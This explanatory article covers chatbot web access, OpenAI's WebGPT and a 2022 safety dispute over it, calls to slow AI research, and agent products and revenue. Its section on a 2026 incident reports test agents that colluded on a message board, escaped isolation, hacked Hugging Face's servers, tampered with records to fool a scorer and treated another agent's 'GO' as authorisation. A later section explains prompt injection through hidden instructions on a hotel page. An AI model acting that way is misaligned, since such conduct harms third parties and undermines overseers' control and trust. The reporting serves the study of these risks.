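# Why AI companies connect chatbots to the web, and why AI research is hard to slow down

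## What do web access, deployment and a slowdown mean here?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic, run on language models. A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and act usefully. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. These chatbots search the web, open pages and, increasingly, book and buy things for their users.

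The companies that sell chatbots also do the research that makes each generation of models more capable. Frontier companies are developers with some of the most capable models, and in September 2026 some of their leaders called for a slowdown. One expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought this could be harder to arrange than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Debates on the subject easily get confused because people use "connecting AI to the internet" and "slowing AI down" to mean several different things.

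### How a language model comes to answer questions

To train a model, developers first gather text from across the internet and remove duplicates and some harmful material. In the next stage, pre-training, the model predicts how a passage continues, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation. Where the two differ, the algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network influences another. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, geography, programming and ordinary fact, because all of these help with prediction.

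Training a leading AI system takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The report puts the cost of developing such a system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The computing power used to train, test and run models is usually called compute.

Pre-training produces a program that continues text but is not yet an assistant. In the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), faculty members asked two versions of the same small model, "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" The version fresh from pre-training continued the question as text. The other version had gone through post-training, the later stage that trains the model to reply.

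Developers do much of that conversion through human-feedback training. People compare the model's answers and judge which are better. The developer uses those judgements to train a second program to predict the score a person would give, then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. This mostly improves the model's manner and judgement, such as when to answer at length, when to refuse and when to admit ignorance. The method rewards whatever answers people approve of, and those are sometimes wrong. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers instead of a person, and developers can reward those that pass.

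None of this supplies the model with news. Its knowledge ends where its training data end, and developers publish the dates. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which the company released on 9 June, so the model was already more than four months behind at release. Knowledge of the last months before the end date is also thin. Anthropic's *Models overview* from 2025 lists training data up to July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but describes the model's knowledge as reliable only up to January of that year, presumably because people keep writing about an event long after it happens.

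A developer can fill such a gap by hand. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The training data for Claude Opus 5, a later model, contained nothing about this, so Anthropic added an account of the suspension, with its dates, to the standing instructions that Opus 5 receives before a conversation begins. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, published the passage. It also directs the model to look for anything newer if it can search, or otherwise to point the user to Anthropic's site. Web search automates this process. Software fetches recent text and adds it to the model's input without changing the model's weights.

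### Three levels of web access

Web access is part of the product built around a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses OpenAI as an example. It calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. Whoever builds the product decides whether it can search the web. OpenAI's *Web search* instructions for people who build agents list three settings, live, cached and disabled, and a user who asks for a search while the tool is off will not get one. A company can therefore connect a finished model to the web, or disconnect it, without retraining it.

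Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan three days in Lisbon in May, with a cheap flight and a central hotel. With no web access, the model writes an itinerary from what it learned in training about geography, transport and food. The itinerary may be quite good, but it may also include a restaurant that closed last winter.

At the lowest level of web access, the model reads search results. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Web search* describes how the model sends the user's query to a search tool and builds its reply from the top results, with no planning of its own. The Lisbon itinerary can now mention a current exhibition or a typical fare, but its quality depends on which pages the search engine ranked highly. If no result gives the museum's closing day, the itinerary may schedule the visit for a Monday, when the museum is closed.

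Browsing goes further, because the model chooses what to read next. The current version of OpenAI's *Web search* has separate actions for running a search, opening a page and finding a passage, and a model can refine its searches as it reads. For a trip to Lisbon, it might open an airline's timetable, find that the cheap flight lands after midnight, and go back to look for hotels with a late check-in. WebGPT, an early prototype from OpenAI, browsed this way with a text-only browser.

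Builders can limit browsing to a list of up to 100 sites or to saved copies of pages. With saved copies, the search tool doesn't access the live internet, so it can look up the history of a castle but not tonight's room prices. On the live web, even a model that only reads pages sends out information, because each query and click goes to someone else's server.

The highest level is acting through accounts. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal, with little step-by-step direction. A model that browses on its own for ten minutes is already an agent, but access to an account also lets it change things in the user's name. OpenAI added an agent that could do this to ChatGPT in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*, when a website required a login, the user signed in through a special browser view,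 and the agent could then check an inbox or fill in forms on the user's behalf.

OpenAI's newer agents, which it calls dots, do this routinely. OpenAI said in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* that they can make travel arrangements. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes one that detects a price cut on a television its user has just bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

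For the Lisbon trip, such an agent could choose the flight, enter the passengers' names and reach the payment step. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the user then reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. The agent pays with a token that stands in for the card number. When the service opened in November 2026, only US subscribers to an expensive plan could use it. Some retailers and service providers also ban agents from their sites, so an airline might block the agent. Steele adds that OpenAI wants agents to have more control over purchases in time.

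Mistakes become more serious with each level. A model that misreads a search result gives its user a bad recommendation, while an agent that makes the same mistake may buy a nonrefundable ticket.

### Four things that a company or a government can slow

Deployment means making a model available to users, whether the public, a company's customers or its own staff. Most frontier companies keep the weights on their own computers and let outsiders use the model through an app or a paid connection, which the company can shut off. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it, and so can do very little to slow its use after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that an open-weight model's safeguards are easier to remove.

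The mildest form of restraint is to hold back a product. The company loses sales immediately, and outsiders can see it holding back, but this restricts only use outside the company.

A company can also delay training a larger model or choose not to train one. This saves a great deal of compute, but the company could still improve its models without making them larger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more compute while they work on an answer.

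A limit on capabilities research would cover those routes too. Capabilities research aims to make models able to do more, while safety research aims to make them behave as intended and to limit the harm they can do. These definitions depend on the purpose of the work, and one piece of work can serve both purposes, which makes a limit harder to enforce. The standard example is human-feedback training, where the same adjustments make a model better behaved and more useful as a product.

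Stopping all AI research is the broadest option. It would stop work on narrow systems that only play chess or rank search results. It would also stop safety research, which most advocates of a slowdown want more time for.

Each of these kinds of restraint comes in degrees. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A halt stops a defined kind of training or research, either temporarily (a pause) or indefinitely (a ban). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for pacing when he wrote that no lab was ready to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes the line from an essay dated three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra.

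Events in late 2026 showed that AI companies can stop releasing models with little effect on their other work. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release them. Meanwhile, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

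According to Mills, employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or to train no new ones. These remedies differ greatly, because internal use would leave a company's researchers with their strongest tool for building the next model, and such tools already do a lot of the work. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reports in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by agents for every workday of human labour. The figure does not separate released models from unreleased ones, but delaying a launch would not lower it.

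Withholding a model doesn't make it harmless either. Unreleased models were behind the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had accepted delays in pre-training a recent model to allow for more security. A company could delay training in this way and still release every product on schedule.

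### How the products and the research connect

AI companies use revenue from their products to help fund research. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, recalled in an interview for T. Rowe Price's *The Long View* that OpenAI was only a research lab for its first seven years, and that it put a subscription on ChatGPT "to pay for compute". In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Friar describes the cycle that followed, in which compute makes stronger models possible, stronger models make better products, and revenue from the products buys more compute. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's compute, measured in electrical power, grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, and its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to over $20 billion. Growth in both does not prove which one drives the other, and a finance chief has good reason to present them as linked. Still, OpenAI introduced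 the subscription to pay for compute, so at least part of the cycle was there from the start. Products also bring in data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes feedback that users send and chats that they allow the company to use. A company that holds a product back therefore gives up some of the money and data for its next model, and may lose both to a rival that has a similar product on sale.

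## What did the first web-browsing models do, and should they have been kept offline?

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, two groups of researchers let language models look things up online. Facebook's model could only search. OpenAI's WebGPT could also follow links and move around a page. In 2022, people who work on AI safety argued in public about whether OpenAI should have built WebGPT. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test and broke into another company's computers, which makes it possible to check some predictions from that argument.

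### A model that could search but not browse

Komeili, Shuster and Weston described the Facebook system in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (July 2021). One part of the system read the conversation so far and wrote a search query. A second part read the conversation and the documents the search returned, five in the experiments, and wrote the reply. Neither part could open a link or search again based on the results.

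The researchers paired paid workers for 9,633 conversations in which only one partner had a search engine, and that partner used it in about 85% of turns. The system learned to copy that partner's queries and replies. It did better than both models with no outside text and models that looked things up in a fixed database.

The system had very little contact with the live web. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, supplied a list of addresses, and the researchers took the text of those pages from a November 2020 copy of the web to keep the comparison with the database fair. The setup also showed that a model can learn to use search results without loading any live pages.

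### How WebGPT worked

WebGPT followed in December. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) started from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, and built it a text-only browser. Jacob Hilton, one of the project's four leaders, gave a safety reason for it in an interview for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*. He said that developers want to be sure that models do what people want and don't state falsehoods or deliberately trick anyone. Quotations make a model's answers easier to check, because the person judging an answer only needs to decide whether the quotations support it, when they might otherwise have to research the whole subject.

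At each step, the model received a written summary with the question, the text at its current place on the page and a few other details. It had to reply with a command. It could send a query to Bing, click a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back or return to the top of the page. It could also quote a passage, which the software saved with the page's title and domain name. The software ignored invalid replies but counted them towards the limit on actions. The model had no memory of earlier steps beyond what the summary recorded.

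Browsing ended when the model issued a command to stop, ran out of actions, or ran out of room for quotations. The model then received the question and the saved passages and wrote an answer. When asked why society treats certain words as "bad", it collected five passages from three websites, including a public radio station's, and cited two of the passages in a short explanation.

GPT-3 could do none of this at first because it had never seen the commands. The researchers therefore had people answer about 6,000 questions using an easier-to-use, graphical version of the same browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the commands these people had used. This kind of training teaches a model to browse, but it is unlikely to make the model's answers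 much better than those of the people it imitates.

To improve on the demonstrators' answers, the researchers used human feedback. They collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, each with its quotations, and used them to train the reward model, a program that scores answers. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point.

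The researchers tried two ways of using the scores. One was reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The other was to leave the model unchanged, have it browse and answer the same question up to 64 times, and keep the highest-scoring answer.

Picking the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning. People preferred the picked answer to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, against 58% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts let the model try many more websites, and let the reward model judge what it had found with hindsight.

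This was a large gain for a method that involved no extra training of the browsing model. A 68% preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points in the model's score, while doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13. If that trend held, the researchers would have needed more than fifty times as many demonstrations to get the same improvement. Their method used more computing power instead. With a limit of 100 actions per attempt, a single answer could take 6,400 browser commands.

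### How good the answers were

The strongest version of WebGPT had 175 billion parameters and made 64 attempts at each question. Judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, with ties counting as half. A model that only imitates people would not normally score above 50%, so the reward model probably explains the higher score. However, an imitator could also slightly exceed 50% by making fewer mistakes than the people it copies.

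Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The best model from an earlier study by another group, which used much less computing power, was preferred 23% of the time. Nakano and colleagues removed the quotations from WebGPT's answers and hired new judges, who received only brief instructions. They considered the result less meaningful than the comparison with the demonstrators because many Reddit questions had attracted only a few low-effort answers, the judges could not easily check facts without sources, and differences in style could reveal which answer was which.

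The researchers also used TruthfulQA, a set of short questions meant to elicit popular misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than every version of GPT-3 tested but worse than people. The comparison with GPT-3 is a little uneven, because people scored WebGPT's answers while a program scored GPT-3's. A model can also score well on truth by declining to answer, and with one set of instructions, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions.

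WebGPT almost always attempted an answer. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you might cut yourself, while GPT-3, given different instructions, predicted seven years of bad luck. But when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, WebGPT used an unreliable source and answered that thought alone can make a wish come true.

### What OpenAI's researchers said about the risks

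Some of the risks Nakano and colleagues described involved trust. Citations make an answer look authoritative, and people tend to rely too heavily on automated systems. The training also rewarded the model for choosing quotations that judges would find convincing, even if they didn't represent the evidence fairly. The researchers saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted a question's assumptions.

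The WebGPT paper separately discusses the risks of live web access, which the model had both during and after training. For example, a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, a model that stumbled on the trick and received a higher score would probably learn through reinforcement learning to do it more often.

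The researchers judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low. It could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and it seemed far from capable of getting around those limits. The more capable a model was, the more evidence of safety they wanted its developer to show before giving it web access, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests to catch bad behaviour early. Their judgment was sound for GPT-3, but it depended on a weak model and a short list of commands, and companies were already working to change both.

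### The 2022 dispute

In August 2022, Hilton posted *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* on LessWrong, an online forum with many members who work on AI safety. He estimated that about 100 of OpenAI's researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on making AI behave as intended and 15 on policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected to counting projects such as WebGPT as safety research. He thought WebGPT was among the most harmful things OpenAI had done.

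Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, defended the project. Neither he nor Hilton was neutral, since Hilton had helped lead the work and *WebGPT* thanks Christiano in its acknowledgements for suggesting it.

Habryka objected to the direction of the research, which he called "reinforcement learning on the internet", though he did not think that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was dangerous in itself. A model on the web can take a huge range of actions, many of them irreversible, and is hard to supervise. Habryka expected that rewarding success there would favour models that plan and act on their own initiative. Because the rewards came from human approval, he also feared that models would learn to deceive the people judging them.

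Habryka's description fits WebGPT only loosely. The version with the best results used no reinforcement learning. It learned by imitation, and its answers were then filtered. In the experiments that did use reinforcement learning, the reward came from a prediction of how people would judge the answer. In the thread, Christiano distinguished this from rewarding a model for long-term consequences on the internet that nobody can follow. Still, the Wikipedia example shows how a reward for good answers could encourage a harmful action. Habryka's objection therefore has more force against a stronger model with more commands than against WebGPT.

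Habryka also thought that WebGPT would lead others to do similar work, and he mentioned that the startup Adept seemed to be doing so. Another participant pointed out that Facebook had published first, so OpenAI might have been following the field. Someone else replied that Facebook's system only attached documents to a conversation and could not send commands of its own. Since the two papers came out only five months apart, somebody else would probably have built a browsing model before long, but we can't tell from this how much OpenAI's example sped up the others.

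Habryka's last worry was that browsing would make AI much more profitable and so speed up its development. Christiano came closest to agreeing with him on this point. He thought that almost all acceleration came from products that attract money and attention, or from building more powerful models directly. In his view, the best case against WebGPT was that it was a "cool thing" that might draw more interest to AI. He could imagine this making the publication harmful on balance, but did not believe it had. Browsing did become part of products that people pay for, so Habryka was right about its commercial value, regardless of how much WebGPT contributed to it.

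#### Was isolation worth the cost?

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, an essay about using truthful language models as practice for making far more capable AI safe, Hilton had already explained why he accepted web access. He argued that as models improve, they need less access to the outside world to cause harm. In his view, restrictions must therefore be severe to bring a meaningful benefit, and severe restrictions hinder research in ways that are hard to justify.

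Habryka said he did not understand this argument, because if a capable model can do great harm with very little access, that sounds like a reason to restrict it more. He was right that Hilton's premise does not by itself favour web access. Hilton's conclusion depends on the drawbacks of restricting access outweighing the benefits, and Hilton did not estimate either. Habryka added that partial isolation could help, since a model with less contact with the world has fewer chances to learn how to manipulate people.

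Avoiding this kind of training would probably have held back little research in 2022, since Habryka knew of almost no other work that trained models so directly on the internet. Facebook's experiment also suggests a compromise that would have sacrificed less than complete isolation. OpenAI could have trained WebGPT to search, click and quote inside a stored copy of the web. Some links would have led nowhere, and the answers would have missed recent events, but neither problem seems fatal to a project about checkable explanations.

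Hilton also argued that connecting early models to the web would reveal problems while the stakes were low, and would give organisations practice in evaluating and monitoring risks. Habryka found this generally reasonable, but he wanted strong safeguards and a clear statement that such research should soon stop. Christiano was more enthusiastic. He thought a successor to WebGPT might show reward hacking, in which a model earns its score in a way its developers did not intend. He argued that such examples would teach researchers a lot, with almost no direct downside.

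Hilton considered the counterargument that, for some period, AI might be able to do serious damage but unable to escape from a sealed test environment. Isolation would be most valuable during that period, and a habit of connecting every model to the web would be most harmful. Hilton was not persuaded, but he suggested thinking carefully before training models on tasks that require real changes in the outside world. Agents that now book and buy things do this kind of work, although a developer could train them on imitation websites.

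#### Were smarter models the bigger danger?

Christiano thought the debate gave web access too much weight. He believed most of the risk came from making models smarter, especially if they pursued goals in ways people did not understand. "We really want dumber models doing more useful things," he wrote. An isolated model is less useful, so a company would need a smarter one to do the same work, which would increase the overall danger.

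Christiano also doubted that isolation would hold back a dangerous model. A model that could cause a catastrophe with a browser could probably find another way, for instance through its part in developing the next model. People who trusted the isolation might also keep a model that they should never have built. He wanted an AI that would not do harm when unsupervised, and he saw little point in restricting it to harmless tools.

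This argument treats intelligence as a single quantity that a company can trade against access. One reply in the thread objected that isolation also affects what a model knows, and that a developer might want a model that is brilliant at its task but ignorant about much else. However, language models learn from text gathered across the internet before anyone gives them a browser. Taking the browser away cuts off recent news and the opportunity to act, but leaves most of that knowledge in place.

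The two men also put rough numbers on their disagreement. Christiano said he would see things very differently if WebGPT accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka guessed 1%, because the project used 4% to 5% of the research staff and seemed close to commercial use. Christiano answered that most of the direct risk came from training smarter models and releasing AI to the public. He would move back towards Habryka's way of counting if they also included indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI raise money. Much of the tenfold gap therefore came from which effects each man counted.

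### The Hugging Face break-in

Four years later, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In a 28 July update to its public notice, OpenAI (2026) said the test environment did not give the models direct internet access. The company had also intended the agents to work separately.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road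 ahead* (2026) that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the expected answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal solutions. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions online. Either way, the attack could not have helped, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers.

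Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because it might help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

METR's findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and kept to seven agreed questions, which did not cover the company's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, although METR says any important removals are noted in the text.

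### Which predictions held up

This incident supports Christiano's doubts about isolation. OpenAI had withheld internet access from the agents, but they got it anyway because they were skilled at finding flaws in software. A model this capable was dangerous even without a browser. Christiano had also warned in the 2022 thread that relying on isolation would make a leak from a laboratory catastrophic, though the damage from this leak fell well short of that.

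Isolation may still be valuable even though the agents escaped. They got out through shared software that they needed for installing programs and that had its own internet connection. A better-designed barrier might have held, and agents with an open browser might have reached outside systems sooner. OpenAI responded by building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access further. The escape also leaves open whether there is a period when dangerous models can still be contained, because nobody knows how the same agents would have done against the stronger barriers.

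There is also evidence for Habryka's fear about rewarding success where people cannot supervise it, though the web was less central than he expected. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the main model and found that training had reinforced attempts to probe the test systems, which became more common as the run went on. OpenAI had not enabled internet access in many of these training environments, so a model could pick up the habit without practising on the web. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks seems to have been enough.

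We can learn less about deception from the incident. Agents did try to tamper with records of their own actions, but in the cases METR saw, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. That is troubling, but Habryka had feared models that hide their aims from the humans who supervise them. The break-in also doesn't show whether WebGPT encouraged other companies to build browsing models or made AI more profitable.

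Events at OpenAI weakened the argument that companies can learn from early failures while the harm is still small. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. When the company dealt with a related security problem on 5 July, about six weeks later, the leaders in charge did not know how significant those signs were. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

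OpenAI did learn from the more damaging failure. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety work, and was still holding back its largest planned training run in late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was also delaying its next model, Astra. After the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, and in September some companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Some of the harm from OpenAI's failure fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. One of the investigators, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

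None of this makes WebGPT look reckless, because GPT-3 could not have done what the agents of 2026 did, even with a better browser. OpenAI's later conduct is easier to criticise by the standard Nakano and colleagues had set, that the evidence of safety should grow with a model's abilities. By 2026 the company had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but did not use it on these tests. It later found that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The models also lacked the protections of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same test. The incident is therefore poor evidence that an ordinary chatbot with web search will behave this way.

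### Pages that mislead a browsing model

A different danger for an ordinary chatbot is that the pages it reads may mislead it. Some pages are wrong, like the source behind WebGPT's answer about wishes. Others may contain instructions aimed at the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels in Lisbon. One hotel's page could include instructions for AI assistants to rank that hotel first or to send the user's details to a certain address, perhaps in text too faint for people to notice. The user's request and the page both reach the model as text, and the model has to determine which instructions to follow.

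As with ordinary mistakes, the harm grows with the model's access. An agent signed in to the user's email could send private messages to a stranger.

A similar problem occurred in the 2026 incident. One agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because it reasoned that this was outside the task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, and it is now building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

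A message from a fellow agent may be more persuasive than a line on a hotel's website, since METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". But the underlying weakness is the same, because text from a source with no authority changed what the agent did.

Each restriction now available to developers leaves a gap. A list of approved sites keeps out unknown pages, but an approved travel site may still carry a hostile review. A saved copy of a page preserves any instructions the page contained. Asking the user to approve a purchase helps only if the user notices that something is wrong. WebGPT's short list of commands gave stronger protection. A model that can only search, follow links and quote can do little harm beyond giving a bad answer, but it also can't do tasks such as booking a hotel.

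## Why are chatbots with web access such attractive products?

Customers want current facts, sources they can check and, increasingly, a chatbot that can do tasks for them. Companies want the income because they have promised to pay for far more computing power than revenue from their present customers can cover. They now sell both models that can only search and quote and agents that can spend a user's money, although the agents are less safe.

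### What search adds to an answer

The simplest way to measure the value of search is to ask a model the same questions with and without it. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) reports this comparison on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one correct answer each. GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, answered 38% correctly from memory, while a version tuned for web search answered 90%.

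An ordinary user would notice a smaller difference from web search than SimpleQA shows. SimpleQA mostly uses questions that OpenAI's models had already gotten wrong, which lowered the score without search. It also required answers that could be confirmed online, which helps a model that can search.

In the same comparison, GPT-4.5, a much larger and more expensive model, scored 63% without search, while a small, cheap version of GPT-4o scored 88% with search. For simple look-ups, then, web access can substitute for a smarter model, as Paul Christiano had argued in the 2022 dispute over WebGPT.

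Web access alone did little for GPT-4o on harder searches. *BrowseComp* (Wei et al., 2025) tested models on 1,266 questions whose answers are very hard to find but easy to confirm. One question asks for a conference paper published within a given span of years, whose first and fourth authors studied at two named universities. GPT-4o answered 0.6% of the questions correctly without browsing and 1.9% with it. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained to search persistently, answered about half correctly. It had also trained on similar tasks, so its score is weaker evidence of how well it does research in general.

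Web access helped GPT-4o very little on these long, difficult searches because the model gave up or followed wrong leads. A company that wants to sell such searches therefore needs a more capable model as well as a browser, which weakens the hope that web access would reduce demand for smarter models.

Links to sources also attract users, though they are less reliable than they look. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that four popular assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. The products have improved since then, and news is a hard test because the facts keep changing. But links reassure people who never open them, so even poor citations can make a product more attractive.

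### Agents that run errands

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both from 2026, do more than answer questions. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own computer and browser in OpenAI's data centres and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A Dot keeps working after the user closes the chat, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions. Both products can access a user's email, logins and calendar, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026).

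OpenAI advertises Dots largely with examples of small household jobs. A Dot might detect that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, or check several websites for a flat within the user's budget. A chatbot without web access could explain how to do these jobs, but the user would still have to do them.

Agents also help companies keep their customers. Someone who has connected an inbox, a calendar and a payment card to one assistant, and taught it their habits, has a reason not to switch. This is probably one reason companies are hurrying to sign people up. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). But an account is easy to open, and this figure does not measure how many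 people let Muse buy anything.

OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September at an event where it launched more than 20 products, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026). Less than a day earlier, it had delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) notes that the agents ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra instead. Because OpenAI could still release a major product that week, the delay was less damaging than it would have been for a company with nothing else to sell.

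### How ChatGPT changed what rivals released

AI companies were not always in a hurry to release chatbots. Before ChatGPT, Google had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, but let the public use it only in limited trials. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It had no web access, and its underlying model was a refined version of technology that OpenAI already sold to programmers. The chat window made this technology popular, and analysts estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within about two months.

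Google announced Bard, a competitor to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put an OpenAI model into its Bing search engine, so one of the first big responses to ChatGPT was a chatbot connected to the web. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March, and OpenAI began adding web browsing to ChatGPT that spring.

An advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, contained a false statement about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have been reacting to the threat from Microsoft as much as to the mistake. Google continued with Bard anyway, and from then on a company that held back a chatbot could see how many users it was giving up.

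### Who pays, and for what

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Paying users can choose plans at $20 or $100 a month, and since September 2026 OpenAI has offered one at $500. Businesses buy accounts for their staff, and programmers pay to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). This figure, which projects recent sales over twelve months, was more than double the figure for 2025 but had hardly moved in two months. The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026) adds that it was nearly 20% below the company's outlook for the quarter, which implies that OpenAI had expected over $60 billion.

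Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier, and roughly 80% of it came from business customers who pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company took in another $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone. More than 11,900 of its customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year.

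At last quarter's rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, well above OpenAI's annualised revenue. The comparison is rough, because the companies may count sales through their cloud partners differently. Still, it suggests that selling mainly to businesses can bring in as much revenue as a chatbot with more than a billion users.

Whether web access is profitable also depends on how customers pay. AI companies bill heavy users by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. An agent that reads forty web pages before it answers may process a hundred times as many tokens as a chatbot that answers without searching the web. Businesses billed by the token pay for all of that reading, but when a subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, the company covers the extra cost and its margin shrinks.

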